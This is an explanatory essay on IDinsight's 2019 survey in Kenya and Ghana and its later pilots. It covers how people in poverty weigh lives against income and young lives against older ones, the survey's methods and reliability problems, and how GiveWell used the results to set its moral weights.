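# IDinsight's 2019 survey of how people in poverty weigh lives against income

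## What GiveWell wanted to know and how the survey asked it

In 2019 the research organisation IDinsight asked about 1,800 people living in poverty in Kenya and Ghana how they weigh saving lives against raising incomes, and young lives against older ones. GiveWell, a US non-profit that researches charities and recommends a few to donors, paid for the work. Its staff had been answering the same questions for years because their recommendations depended on the answers. They had very little evidence of what people in poverty would say. The respondents resembled the people GiveWell's recommended charities serve, but IDinsight did not choose them from those charities' recipients.

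### Moral weights

The charities that GiveWell recommends do different kinds of good. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes insecticide-treated bed nets, mainly to prevent deaths among young children. GiveDirectly gives out cash, which raises the recipients' consumption. GiveWell (2017) estimated that it cost about $7,000 to avert one young child's death with nets, and about $1,200 to double a household's consumption for a year with cash. A donor with $7,000 could therefore expect to avert one death or to double the consumption of nearly six households for a year. No trial of nets or cash can settle which is better. Asked about the comparison, the development economist Esther Duflo replied that it would take a judgement about the importance of health against, say, a new roof, and "that's one I'm not prepared to make".

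GiveWell holds that nobody who gives money away can avoid weighing different good outcomes against each other. It gives each outcome a number, called a moral weight, so that it can compare programmes with different outcomes. Doubling one person's consumption for one year counts as 1, a unit that GiveWell (2025) still uses. At the 2017 costs, and assuming five people per household, $7,000 in cash buys about 29 person-years of doubled consumption. Leaving other benefits aside, nets are the better buy only if averting a child's death weighs more than 29. A donor who picks nets without thinking of a number has acted as though the weight were above 29. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* applies the same reasoning to every policymaker and foundation with a limited budget.

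Before the survey, GiveWell set its weights by taking the median of figures submitted by its staff, according to its *Research on Moral Weights* (2019). The two most important comparisons were between averting a death and doubling consumption, and between averting the death of a child under five and averting the death of anyone older.

Staff members reached their figures in different ways. Redfern, Gould and colleagues (2019) sorted their explanations by theme in *Beneficiary Preferences Proposal for Scale-Up, 2019*. Most staff started from published estimates of what people will pay to lower their risk of dying, and many then adjusted these by intuition because they came from much richer populations. To compare deaths at different ages, several used a scale for a person's engagement with the world that rises from 0 to 1 over the early years of life. Others considered how strong an interest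 in living, or how much self-awareness, a person has at a given age. Most multiplied by the years of life lost. Most also counted lost earnings, and some counted the grief of relatives. A few considerations lowered the value of preventing a death relative to raising incomes: parents who lose a young child may have another, and higher consumption itself prevents some deaths. Most people left out at least one of these themes, in effect giving it a weight of zero.

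GiveWell also consulted philosophers and a few donors, but the donors mostly preferred to defer to GiveWell. GiveWell later named two faults in the procedure. Staff knew little about the lives of the people affected, and the weights could shift from year to year only because the staff had changed.

### What evidence there was

The published estimates that staff relied on measure the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the most a person would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If 1,000 people would each pay $50 to lower their own risk by 1 in 1,000, together they would pay $50,000 to prevent an average of one death, so the VSL is $50,000. The VSL is not the amount a person would pay to avoid certain death.

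Economists estimate what people would pay in two ways. They infer revealed preferences from what people do, such as taking dangerous jobs for extra wages, and they collect stated preferences by asking hypothetical questions. Nearly all of this research comes from richer countries, and the few African results were hard to use. *Beneficiary Preferences Pilot* (2018), IDinsight's report on its first fieldwork, cites two revealed-preference studies. One estimated a VSL of $577,000 for African travellers choosing how to get to or from Sierra Leone's airport, but these travellers were fairly wealthy. The other used the choice of cleaner water sources in rural Kenya to estimate a VSL of $769 for a child, but it is unclear whether the parents knew how much the water affected a child's chance of survival.

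Analysts therefore extrapolate from rich countries, and the result depends on the income elasticity of VSL they assume. This is the percentage by which VSL changes when income changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 1, someone with half the income has half the VSL, and if it is above 1, they have less than half.

In *How we measured the value of a statistical life*, Li (2020) worked through an example for GiveDirectly's recipients in western Kenya, who each consumed $286 a year. The example started from a US VSL of $9.7 million and a US income of $53,107 per head, about 186 times the recipients' consumption. With an elasticity of 1, dividing the US VSL by 186 gives $52,238. With an elasticity of 1.5, which earlier research recommended for low-income settings, dividing by 186 to the power of 1.5, or roughly 2,530, gives $3,833. Two rules of thumb, 100 and 160 times annual income, give $28,600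 and $45,760.

If doubling a recipient's consumption for a year costs about $286, an averted death is worth about 183 such doublings at the higher figure and about 13 at the lower one. The break-even weight in the example of nets and cash above was 29, so which charity came out ahead would depend entirely on the choice of elasticity.

### The pilots in Kwale

It was unclear whether asking people would produce usable answers, so during 2018 IDinsight tested 15 methods in Kwale County, Kenya, which it had picked for its poverty and its high rates of malaria and parasitic worms. Two other counties also qualified, but aid surveys were so common there that residents might have answered differently. The four rounds of testing covered 166 people in February and March, 71 in August, 34 in October and 152 in November. The total is 423, although Redfern and colleagues report around 350. The interviewers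 mostly reached women and often changed the questions, sometimes daily, so IDinsight used the pilots to choose methods rather than to measure preferences.

One early decision was to ask about outcomes, such as a lower risk of death, rather than programmes. How much a household would pay for a bed net depends partly on how comfortable the net is to sleep under. People also may not know how much a net reduces malaria deaths, as Li points out.

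In the pilots, IDinsight also tried to work from real choices. Interviewers asked what amount of cash would be as good as a deworming tablet or a bed net. For one of the two products, respondents then received either the cash or the product, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. IDinsight hoped to use these amounts to work out how much people valued a lower risk of death. But people named the market price of products they knew. GiveWell adds that demand for unfamiliar products may have reflected doubts about whether they worked.

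Other methods failed for other reasons:

- Nearly everyone refused to say how many lives of one age equal one life of another, or how much income would make up for a year of life.
- A choice between moving to a safer village and moving to a richer one packed in too much information, and many people turned down the riskier village at any income.
- People who could not read struggled to keep six policy goals in mind while ranking them. When they divided a budget between goals instead, some split it evenly because that seemed fair.
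- Willingness to pay to avoid malaria symptoms hardly differed between mild and severe malaria.

Two problems shaped the final questions. The first was that respondents lacked cash. When interviewers asked what they would pay for a drug against a fatal disease, they often named no more than the money they could get hold of, even when asked to imagine that someone would lend them more. IDinsight's *High Level Results Summary* reports that small instalments over a long period seemed to solve this, since the buyer needs only the first payment right away.

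The other problem was that the question set saving lives directly against giving cash. In a Kenyan comparison with 42 people, 79 percent always chose life when one option saved a life and the other gave only cash. The share fell to 19 percent when both options saved lives and gave cash. IDinsight suspected that the direct version pushed people towards the answer that sounded good, and it adopted the mixed version for the main survey.

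In March 2019 GiveWell granted $474,374 for the full study, most of it for IDinsight's staff and about $104,000 for fieldwork. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)* says the results might not be very reliable. It gives a 35 percent chance that, by the end of 2020, the results would lead at least four GiveWell staff members to change one of their main weights by a quarter or more.

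### Who answered

GiveWell's recommended charities reached the most people in East and West Africa, so IDinsight chose Kenya to represent the east and Ghana to represent the west. Nigeria had more recipients than any other country on the shortlist, but IDinsight passed over it because it was holding elections in 2019 and IDinsight worried about safety.

*Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team found its respondents between May and September 2019. The team deliberately chose four areas with high poverty and child mortality and a mix of religions: Migori and Kilifi Counties in Kenya, and Karaga and Jirapa Districts in Ghana. Within each area, they drew smaller districts at random, and then villages (80 percent of the sample) or urban communities (20 percent). Community leaders ranked the households by wealth,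 and the team checked the ranking with the Poverty Probability Index, a short questionnaire that estimates how likely a household is to be poor. The team chose at random whether to interview a man or a woman in each household.

The team interviewed 1,846 people from poor households and 246 from better-off ones. The better-off group was used only for checks and comparisons, and the main analysis covers 1,820 poor respondents. Their average age was 40, and 54 percent were women. About 44 percent could read and write (68 percent in Kenya and 19 percent in Ghana). Average consumption was about $751 per person a year in PPP-adjusted dollars, which correct for local prices. In ordinary dollars, the published average is $297 in IDinsight's 2019 report and $329 in the 2024 article. The sample does not represent either country as a whole, because the team looked only for poor households in high-poverty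 areas.

### The questions about one's own risk

The interview began with a lesson in probability. Using pictures of 1,000 people with some coloured in, the interviewer explained chance through a lottery and then through roads with more or fewer accidents. To test understanding, the interviewer asked which lottery is easier to win, one with a chance of 5 in 1,000 or one with 10 in 1,000, and which road is riskier, one where 1 in 1,000 people die or one where 3 in 1,000 do. A harder question compared 1 in 100 with 2 in 1,000. After a wrong answer, the interviewer explained again, up to twice, and recorded how many explanations the respondent needed. The main VSL estimates exclude respondents who showed poor understanding, but the harder question did not count towards that judgement.

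The interviewer next described an imaginary disease. Over the next ten years, 20 of every 1,000 people in the village would catch it and die. A new medicine would lower that risk to 15 in 1,000, or to 10 in 1,000 in another version of the question, but the public clinic did not stock it. The interviewer asked how much the respondent would pay for the medicine today, and then how much they would pay if they could spread the payments over the ten years, at intervals they chose. Respondents saw a card with a range of prices to help them think, but they could name any amount.

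Everyone answered for both sizes of risk reduction. The analysts calculated the VSL by multiplying the total payment by 200 for the cut of 5 in 1,000, or by 100 for the cut of 10 in 1,000. If payments were strictly proportional to the risk reduction, people would pay twice as much for the larger cut, and both calculations would give the same VSL. A scope test checks whether they do, and the pilots had already suggested that it would be hard to pass.

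Respondents who looked after a child in the household answered the same questions for one of the children, chosen at random. The survey varied the order of the two risk cuts and whether the respondent's own risk or the child's came first. In Kenya, half the respondents heard about a vaccine instead of a medicine. In Ghana, everyone heard about a medicine because the two local languages did not distinguish clearly enough between the two words.

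### The questions about the community

In the choice experiments, respondents chose between two programmes for the community, as a leader would. Before the experiment on lives and cash, the interviewer explained what a cash transfer is and asked the respondent to list what it could do for a household. In a typical choice, programme A saved six children under five and gave $1,000 each to five families, while programme B saved five children and gave $1,000 each to ten families. A respondent who picked A valued saving one more child above giving five more transfers.

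Each person faced three such choices, and the number of transfers ranged from 15 to 105 in the final design. (One table in the 2024 article lists each transfer as $100, but the text and appendix put it at $1,000.) The number of children was always five or six, because wider differences had provoked emotional reactions in the pilots and made people less willing to engage. If a respondent chose the same side every time, the interviewer raised the offer to 1,000 transfers and then to 10,000, or $10 million in all.

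Redfern and colleagues turned the choices into a value with a logit model, a standard way of estimating preferences from choices between two options. It gives each child's life a value β₁ and each transfer a value β₂. If programme A saves ΔL more lives than B and gives ΔT more transfers (a negative number when it gives fewer), then

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁ΔL + β₂ΔT)).

The ratio β₁/β₂ is the number of $1,000 transfers that people value as much as one child's life. The model assumes that everybody has the same preferences, which Redfern and colleagues call unrealistic, but three choices per person were too few to estimate individual values. It also requires people to switch between the extra life and the transfers at some point, because someone who chooses the extra life at every offer reveals a minimum value for it but no maximum.

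The other experiment compared lives only with other lives. Respondents chose, for example, between saving 300 people under five and saving 500 people aged 19 to 40. Each programme saved between 100 and 500 people in one of four age groups (under 5, 5 to 18, 19 to 40, and over 40). The same kind of model then estimated the value of a life in each group relative to the life of a child under five.

Both experiments included a choice in which one programme was plainly better, and both repeated an earlier choice to see whether the answer stayed the same. The analysis used only people who passed both checks.

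### Private and ethical preferences

What a person would pay for medicine to reduce their own risk is a private preference. The money comes out of their household's budget, so a poor person's answer is low partly because they are poor. The choice experiments were meant to measure ethical preferences, which Redfern and colleagues define in the 2019 proposal as preferences about what happens to others when one is completely unaffected oneself. Choosing for the community costs the respondent nothing and requires no grasp of small probabilities. It also leaves room for ideas of fairness, which a question about one's own medicine does not.

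The distinction is less clear in practice. The programmes were for the respondent's own community, and the transfers went to poor households there, which could include the respondent's. The question about a child's medicine also falls on both sides, since a parent pays from the family budget for someone else's survival. Still, a person could, without contradicting themselves, pay little for their own medicine and refuse any amount of cash for the village in exchange for a child's life. If the two methods gave different values, that alone would not show that either was flawed.

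## What respondents answered and how reliable the answers are

### What people would pay

On average, respondents would pay about $204 over ten years for a medicine that lowered a young child's risk of dying by 5 in 1,000. That is $1.70 a month, or about 7 percent of what one person in the sample consumed. Multiplying the unrounded payment by 200 gives a VSL of $40,763 for children under five. For people aged 5 and over, the average payment was about $169 and the VSL $33,798. GiveWell reports these 2019 figures in ordinary dollars. Redfern and colleagues use PPP-adjusted dollars, which makes the VSLs about 2.3 times as large, at $93,029 for children under five and $78,577 for adults.

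These values are high compared with some extrapolations but not others. Redfern and colleagues would have predicted a PPP-adjusted VSL of about $14,000 for people this poor, using the recommended income elasticity of 1.5, and the adults' answers imply more than five times that. But the rule of thumb of 100 times annual income gives $76,000, almost exactly what the survey found, and 160 times gives $121,000. IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* (2019) reports extrapolations for this population from $3,000 to $69,000 in ordinary dollars, and the survey's $40,763 is well within that range. Studies in Tanzania and Burkina Faso, which also asked poor people what they would pay, found values of a similar size relative to income.

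Some patterns in the answers make sense. Richer respondents and those more satisfied with their lives offered more, and men offered more than women. But all the characteristics that Redfern and colleagues tested, including region, age and religion, together explained only about 5 percent of the variation in the amounts offered.

### Whether people understood the risks

About 62 percent of respondents passed the comprehension checks and entered the main VSL estimates. People failed if they got a basic probability question wrong even after an explanation, or if they misjudged at first which of two people was more likely to die. They also failed if they preferred the weaker medicine at the same price or offered more money for it. On the question about two people, 84 percent were right at first, compared with 88 percent in an earlier study in the US and Canada. The pass rate was 72 percent in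 Ghana and 54 percent in Kenya, although far fewer of the Ghanaian respondents could read. Literacy may matter little here, or interviewers in the two countries may have explained the questions differently. Including the respondents who failed raises the adult VSL from $78,577 to $99,869.

On the harder question, which did not count towards these checks, only 34 percent of respondents initially recognized that 1 in 100 is a greater risk than 2 in 1,000. About 92 percent had answered correctly after up to two explanations. An appendix to the 2024 article gives 84 percent, but it appears to swap two rows of a table. GiveWell calculates that at most 55 percent of the people included in the VSL estimates answered correctly at first.

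In the 2018 pilots the figure was 37 percent, and GiveWell asked whether that was worse than guessing. IDinsight's *Responses to GiveWell Questions* (2019) replied that people who do not understand fractions compare the 2 with the 1 and choose 2 in 1,000. They can still tell that a cut of 10 in 1,000 is better than a cut of 5 in 1,000, so they can pass every check. But they may have little idea how small either cut is, and the VSL calculation multiplies their answer by 100 or 200, which assumes that they know. GiveWell's staff, who often work with small probabilities, were "very confused" about how to answer such questions.

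In the scope test, 70% of respondents offered more for a medicine that cut the risk of death by 10 in 1,000 than for one that cut it by 5 in 1,000. Among those who passed the comprehension checks, the average offer was $754 for the larger cut, nearly double the $393 for the smaller one (in PPP-adjusted dollars). However, everyone answered both questions, so respondents could have used their first offer to work out their second.

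The first answers are more informative because respondents had no earlier offer to start from. People who first heard about the cut of 5 in 1,000 offered $452, while those who first heard about the cut of 10 in 1,000 offered $668, or 48 percent more for twice the protection. Dividing each unrounded offer by the size of the cut gives a VSL of $90,453 for the first group and $66,795 for the second. The survey assigned the order at random, so apart from chance, the gap comes from the question rather than from how much the two groups value their lives. Among all respondents, including those who failed the checks, the first offers were $525 and $620, a difference of only 18 percent, so screening for comprehension helped but did not make offers proportional to the size of the cut.

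In a more extreme case from the pilots, 94 people in Kwale were asked what they would pay for vaccines that lowered their risk of death by 1 in 1,000 or by 30 in 1,000, according to IDinsight's *Beneficiary Preferences* (2018). They offered an average of $117 for the weaker vaccine and $254 for the stronger one, about twice as much for 30 times the protection. The weaker vaccine implies a VSL of $117,000 and the stronger one about $8,500. As GiveWell points out, the main survey would probably have found a much lower value of life if it had asked about much larger cuts in risk.

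IDinsight responds that other populations also offer too little extra for larger risk reductions. In a Chinese study, doubling the risk reduction raised the average offer only from $91 to $118, and in a Mongolian one from $83 to $97. In IDinsight's own online survey of Americans, offers rose from $706 to $1,002 when the risk reduction grew from 5 to 9 in 1,000. GiveWell quotes a review that found the problem is common in rich countries too. So the respondents in Kenya and Ghana were not unusually confused, but this does not make the VSL more trustworthy. The problem also casts doubt on the rich-country estimates behind the extrapolations.

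A better defence is that the answers don't need scaling if the survey asks about cuts in risk the same size as those GiveWell's charities achieve. IDinsight planned to do this, but according to GiveWell, the main reason for choosing 5 in 1,000 was to make the results comparable with other VSL studies.

Other problems probably lowered the amounts people offered. Some people named only the money they had, despite the offer of instalments, and others thought of what medicine normally costs. When interviewers asked 675 people why they would pay different amounts for themselves and for their child, 72 mentioned market prices. All 72 had offered less for the child, and one said children's medicines are always cheaper. The survey may therefore understate how much parents value a child's survival compared with their own.

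### Lives against cash

In the choice experiment on lives and cash, 88 percent of respondents passed both checks, which were easier than the ones on probability.

The ratio of the logit model's two coefficients was 91.1, so respondents valued one child's life about as much as 91 transfers of $1,000. That is about $91,000 in ordinary dollars, more than twice the figure from willingness to pay. The estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error is 44 transfers, so a 95 percent confidence interval would run from under $5,000 to nearly $180,000.

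Few respondents probably held a view close to the average. About 38 percent always chose to save the extra child, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers. Another 8 percent always chose the cash. The remaining 54 percent switched at some point, about half of them at $30,000 or less per life.

The two countries differed sharply:

| | Kenya | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Never-switchers | 24% | 52% |
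| Value of a child's life in the choice experiment | $14,499 | $200,877 |
| Standard error of that value | $67,173 | $1,352,999 |
| Adult VSL from willingness to pay (PPP-adjusted) | $88,080 | $71,567 |

The standard errors are so large that neither country's value in the choice experiment differs reliably from zero or from the other country's. The Ghanaian figure is also above the range people considered in the choices used to estimate it. The model used only each person's first three choices, none of which offered more than 105 transfers.

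The Ghanaians were willing to pay less for the medicine than the other sample, though consumption was nearly the same in both. If they simply valued survival more, they should have offered more. Their refusals are therefore more likely to come from a moral rule about life and money, or from a low opinion of cash transfers, than from an unusually high value on staying alive.

Some people who are not poor also refuse to trade lives for cash. In IDinsight's online survey of Americans, 30 percent always chose to save the extra life and 10 percent always chose the cash. In new pilots that IDinsight ran in 2025, about a quarter of respondents again refused to switch, much like the Kenyans in 2019.

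### The reasons people gave

IDinsight's *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019) draws on 47 interviews, which lasted 90 minutes on average. Many respondents believed, often for religious reasons, that life has a value of its own which no sum of money can match. GiveWell quotes a woman in Migori: "Life is very important and cannot be valued using cash."

Others thought about what a child might become. Attah (all names are pseudonyms), a 52-year-old farmer in Jirapa, would rather save a very sick child than help the rest of the child's poor family, because the child "still has a lot of potential to support the family". When the sick person was an adult, Attah chose the money. He was judging by consequences, and partly counting the child's future income as a reason to save the child.

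A third reason was distrust of cash. Patience, a 49-year-old woman also living in Jirapa, expected households to waste the money on alcohol and food, and did not trust herself to spend it well either. She would rather have fertiliser, which she could use only on the farm. Redfern and colleagues found that some never-switchers refused for reasons like hers. Their choices are weak evidence of how they weigh a life against higher consumption, because they doubted that cash would raise consumption for long.

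Respondents' beliefs about what works could also lead them to choose cash. Ali, a night guard in Kilifi, said that "poverty is a disease that is worse than malaria" and would have spent $10,000 on transfers rather than bed nets. He thought no amount of spending on nets would reduce deaths, because people choose whether to sleep under them. But when interviewers described one very sick child, he chose to save the child. His own 12-year-old daughter had died the year before. These interviews show that people with similar values could give opposite answers because they disagreed about what nets or cash would achieve, but IDinsight picked them for their detail, so they cannot show how common each reason was.

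### Young lives and older ones

When respondents chose between saving people of different ages, they strongly favoured the young. Redfern and colleagues estimated the value of a life in each age group relative to the life of a child under five:

| Age group | Both countries | Kenya | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 to 18 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 19 to 40 | 0.11 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
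| Over 40 | −0.71 | −0.27 | −1.52 |

Taken literally, a negative value means that people would rather let someone over 40 die than save them for free, but Redfern and colleagues do not believe this. Their interviewees argued that the young have not yet had their share of life, that the weakest need protection, and that children have more to contribute in future. None argued that saving older people was bad. Attah came closest, calling the elderly a burden and saying "they take more than they provide", but he was explaining why he would give money to the rest of the family instead. A smaller test using a different method found a positive value for people over 40.

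The model is a more likely explanation. People chose the over-40 group least often, so the model had little data for estimating that group's value. It also assumes that a programme's value rises in proportion to the number of people it saves. If respondents pick the children whether the programmes save 100 children and 500 older people or 500 children and 100 older people, the model can fit this pattern best by giving each older person a value below zero. This may also have pulled down the value for people aged 19 to 40, so the figure of 0.11 is somewhat doubtful too.

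For this reason IDinsight recommended leaving out the over-40s. The value of a child under five is then 1.9 times that of an older person, compared with 3.7 times when they are included. Willingness to pay gives a ratio of only 1.2, and people offered about as much for children aged 5 to 18 as for themselves. Studies in rich countries typically find that people value a child's life about twice as much as an adult's.

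The methods all give young children the highest value, but their results otherwise have little in common. In PPP-adjusted dollars, the choice experiments give a value of $228,755 for a child under five and $25,163 for an adult under 40, while the willingness-to-pay questions give $93,029 and $83,715. Redfern and colleagues think that the strong preference for the young is real and that the willingness-to-pay questions fail to capture it. This is plausible because parents pay for a child's medicine out of a tight budget and may have the usual price in mind.

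IDinsight's overall estimates hide this disagreement. *Measuring people's preferences* gives central values of $65,906 for children under five and $40,721 for people five and older. These equal the simple averages of the willingness-to-pay and choice-experiment values.

### What people say and what they buy

Both methods rely on what people told an interviewer, so they could agree and still both be wrong. Some respondents may have chosen a child's life over cash to avoid seeming callous, an example of social desirability bias. The pilots offer some evidence of this. When the choice was directly between a life and cash, 79 percent of the Kenyans always chose life, compared with only 18 percent of the Americans, who answered online with no interviewer present. The main survey used the mixed version of the question, but the share of respondents who never switched was still twice the 19 percent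 in the pilot, so the new wording may not have removed the bias.

Hypothetical bias is the other risk. Respondents didn't have to pay for the medicine, and it is easy to promise small instalments for ten years when no one will collect them. Respondents had also never divided up a community's aid money. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots* (2025) still lists social desirability, the never-switchers and the reliance on small probabilities among the survey's main weaknesses.

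People's purchases suggest a much lower value of life than the survey found. Poor households generally spend little on preventive health goods, and the study of water sources in rural Kenya implied a VSL of $769 for a child, about one-fiftieth of the survey's figure. Answers about life satisfaction also suggest that respondents give more weight to money than their choices indicated. On a ladder from 0 to 10, respondents placed themselves at 2.8 on average. Those with twice the consumption placed themselves 0.4 steps higher, while those with a health condition placed themselves 0.3 steps lower. But these are only correlations, and living with an illness is not comparable to dying.

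Low spending on prevention is weak evidence of how much parents value a child's life, too. Parents may not know how much a product lowers a child's risk, may put off buying it, or may not have the cash that day. Wage data, the usual source for revealed preferences in rich countries, rarely cover informal work and so miss many of the poorest people.

Attah said that people who get money want to eat well and forget about health until they fall ill, so some would not spend cash on nets. But he would have spent the whole $10,000 for his village on nets. If many people are like him, their spending understates how much they care about preventing deaths, though that doesn't mean $40,763 or $91,049 is the right figure.

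## How GiveWell turned the answers into moral weights

### From dollars to weights

The survey produced dollar values, but GiveWell's unit is a year of doubled consumption for one person. To convert them, IDinsight divided each value by $286, the yearly consumption of a typical GiveDirectly recipient and so roughly the cost of doubling it, leaving out the cost of delivering the money. For a child under five, the VSL from the willingness-to-pay questions becomes

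$40,763 / $286 ≈ 143.

On this measure, averting one young child's death is worth as much as doubling the consumption of 143 people for a year. GiveWell set the converted figures beside its own weights from before and after the survey:

| | Averting a death under age 5 | Averting a death at age 5 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Median of GiveWell's staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay (VSL) | 143 | 118 |
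| Survey, choice experiments | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell's provisional weights, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |

GiveWell also gives the staff's figure for young children as 48. IDinsight converted the staff's weight for a young child into dollars and got about $14,000. IDinsight's own three estimates ranged from $38,000 to $115,000.

GiveWell had not yet checked the conversion when it published these figures. The choice of $286 matters little, because the respondents consumed about $297 a year, and dividing by that gives 137 instead of 143. The assumption that every dollar is equally valuable matters more. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth less to people who already have more. A dollar that someone gives up for medicine is then worth more to them than the average dollar of a gift that doubles their consumption. A common assumption is that well-being rises with the logarithm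 of consumption. If so, when 286 people who each consume $286 a year give up $1 each, they lose about 1 unit of well-being in total, while doubling one person's consumption adds only ln 2, or about 0.69. The willingness-to-pay weight for a young child would then be 143 / ln 2, or about 206.

### Why GiveWell moved only part of the way

GiveWell's new weight of 100 was lower than every figure from the survey. The change more than doubled the weight for young children but raised the weight for everyone else by less than a fifth. GiveWell had thought people might prefer to save adults, who look after others and earn money, but the survey made it doubt this. Respondents valued young children above older people under both of the survey's methods, but GiveWell gave the two groups equal weight. It called equal weights a default that many people would find reasonable when so much was uncertain, and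 it chose round numbers to show how imprecise the weights were.

GiveWell was cautious partly because it saw the survey as one study in a larger literature, in which some studies of richer people had found lower values of life. It was also cautious because the average in the choice experiment depended heavily on the never-switchers. About 35 percent of respondents either always chose the cash or switched to it at $30,000 or less per life. Since $30,000 converts to a weight of about 105, a weight of 100 is lower than the choices of roughly two-thirds of respondents imply.

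Besides the survey, GiveWell credited "other, independent arguments" for giving more weight to health. It had begun to work out the weights implied by different approaches, including research on VSL, effects on life satisfaction, and philosophical views such as total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being. It planned to take a weighted average of the results. GiveWell kept these rough calculations internal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise from 47 to 100 came from the survey.

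GiveWell could have reached similar numbers without the survey. In 2017 it had estimated the weights implied by what governments and other institutions do. GiveWell now restates those weights as 93 for a child under five and 75 for anyone older.

To see what the change could do, suppose two programmes cost the same. One prevents the deaths of two children under five, and the other doubles consumption for 150 people for a year, which is worth 150 under any of the weights.

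| Weight for a child under five | Value of averting two deaths | Better programme |
|---|---|---|
| 47 (staff median) | 94 | Doubling consumption |
| 100 (November 2019) | 200 | Averting deaths |
| 143 (willingness to pay) | 286 | Averting deaths |
| 318 (choice experiments) | 636 | Averting deaths |

The decision changes at a weight of 75, so raising the weight from 47 to 100 reverses it. Raising the weight further, from 100 to 318, would matter only if the other programme doubled consumption for more than 200 people.

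### Whether the new weights moved money

Few decisions were that close in 2019. GiveWell said that the new weights "did not have a major impact" on how it recommended dividing money among charities that year. It had also tried plausible but quite different weights, which did not change its near-term plans much either. This may be because nets were already ahead of cash. At 2017 costs, the two broke even at a weight of 29, so the staff's weight of 47 already favored nets, and a weight of 100 favored them more.

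IDinsight describes a larger effect. It wrote in *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* that respondents' preferences "pushed GiveWell to give more funds to health charities", above all those that prevent deaths in early childhood. Its project page, *Using people's preferences and values to inform funding decisions*, presents the survey as proof that preferences can directly influence large funding allocations.

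Both accounts could be right if the effect came after 2019. GiveWell acknowledged in *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025) that its weights partly explain why it has given more to health programmes than to livelihoods programmes, which aim to raise incomes. When an averted death has a weight of around 100, few livelihoods programmes are cost-effective enough for GiveWell to fund.

GiveWell illustrates this with a simplified calculation. It rates each programme's cost-effectiveness as a multiple of that of cash transfers. Suppose a life-saving programme scores 10 and a livelihoods programme scores 6, a gap that now decides where the money goes. If GiveWell counted extra consumption twice as heavily, the livelihoods programme would score 12. The life-saving programme would also rise to 12, because programmes that save children's lives usually improve the children's later earnings too.

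The value GiveWell places on saving lives relative to increasing consumption affects its funding, and the survey helped to set that value. But GiveWell already favoured health before the survey, and IDinsight does not estimate how much funding changed because of it.

### The donor survey of 2020

GiveWell soon wanted separate values for newborns, one-year-olds and stillbirths, because many of its programmes prevent deaths in infancy. IDinsight had not asked about newborns, and its results for narrow age bands were erratic. Respondents appeared to value children aged 7 and 8 much more than those aged 6 or 9, which GiveWell suspected was a fluke of small samples.

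In 2020 GiveWell therefore asked about 70 of its largest donors whom they would rather save at different ages, and why. It did not ask them to compare lives with income. GiveWell (2020) then combined three sets of age weights:

value at each age = 60% donors' answers + 10% one staff member's weights + 30% years of life lost.

The staff member's weights dated from 2018 and were close to the staff median. Years of life lost are the years a person could have expected to live had they not died. GiveWell included this measure partly because health researchers commonly use it and partly as a stand-in for IDinsight's results, which GiveWell found broadly similar but "too jagged" to use directly.

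As a result, no answer from Kenya or Ghana enters the age formula, and the stand-in is a loose one. In the choice experiments, a person aged 19 to 40 counted for only about a tenth as much as a child under five, although such a person has far more than a tenth of the child's remaining years. (That estimate is itself doubtful, as the previous section explains.)

The donors got the largest share mainly because GiveWell found their answers the most plausible. Under a years-of-life-lost measure, a stillbirth counts for nothing and a death just after birth counts for a great deal, whereas the donors' values rose gradually from late pregnancy into early childhood. The donors also valued people between about 10 and 60 somewhat more than their remaining years would suggest, which GiveWell thought sensible because people of these ages are the most likely to have dependants. But most of the donors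 were men, and GiveWell acknowledged that the donors knew little about the lives of the people its programmes serve.

The formula set only the relative values of different ages. To compare them with consumption, GiveWell scaled the results so that the values for a malaria death under five and a malaria death at five or over still averaged 100. The resulting weights were 116.9 for the younger group and 83.1 for the older group. The change made the malaria and vitamin A charities look 4 to 13 percent more cost-effective relative to GiveDirectly.

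In November 2021 GiveWell updated its data on the ages at which people die of malaria. It kept the value for each age, but the average became 116.3 for young children and 73.2 for older people. The mean of these two figures is now about 95. A young child's death from malaria counts about 1.6 times as much as an older person's, between the ratios of 1.2 and 1.9 that IDinsight drew from its two methods.

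GiveWell did not use the survey more directly because, it wrote, "we don't really trust the results as providing a coherent and accurate picture". It was concerned about the difficult arithmetic and social desirability bias, and about the never-switchers' answers, which implied that a life is worth more than $10 million. GiveWell called this "an extraordinary result without extraordinary evidence" and argued that, if it were an accurate guide to policy, governments in poor countries should be acting very differently. GiveWell also did not fully understand the respondents' reasons, and worried that some might rest on opinions it fundamentally disagreed with.

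Even so, GiveWell kept the ratio of 100, which it had adopted provisionally in November 2019, because it had gathered no new evidence on the value of consumption. It based all its later weights on that ratio.

### The pilots of 2025

In January 2025 GiveWell granted IDinsight $299,083 to look for better evidence. About $30,000 was for reviewing research on revealed preferences, and the rest was for piloting new survey methods. GiveWell also wanted to know how people value outcomes that the 2019 survey left out, such as avoiding illness or having access to contraception.

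GiveWell did not expect the work to change its weights much. In *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots* (2025), its staff recorded a 5 percent chance that the review would change the weight of 116 for a young child by more than half. They gave a 70 percent chance that GiveWell would decide by the end of 2025 to fund a follow-up survey, and a 15 percent chance that such a survey, if funded, would change the weight by more than half by the end of 2026. Multiplying the last two gives about a 10 percent chance that GiveWell would fund a survey and that it would change the weight by that much.

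IDinsight began with qualitative interviews in Homa Bay, Kenya, in March 2025. In May and June it ran larger pilots in Machakos, Kenya, and Bahraich, in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, with a planned 100 people in each country. IDinsight tried several ways to get more reliable answers about lives and consumption:

- Interviewers asked respondents to explain the questions back to them and to rate how certain they were of their answers.
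- To reduce hypothetical bias, they gave people time to think and used "cheap talk", a short script that typically warns people that they may answer differently when a choice is not real.
- In "inferred valuation", respondents predicted what other people would choose and could earn a reward. This lets people reveal an unpopular view without admitting that they hold it.
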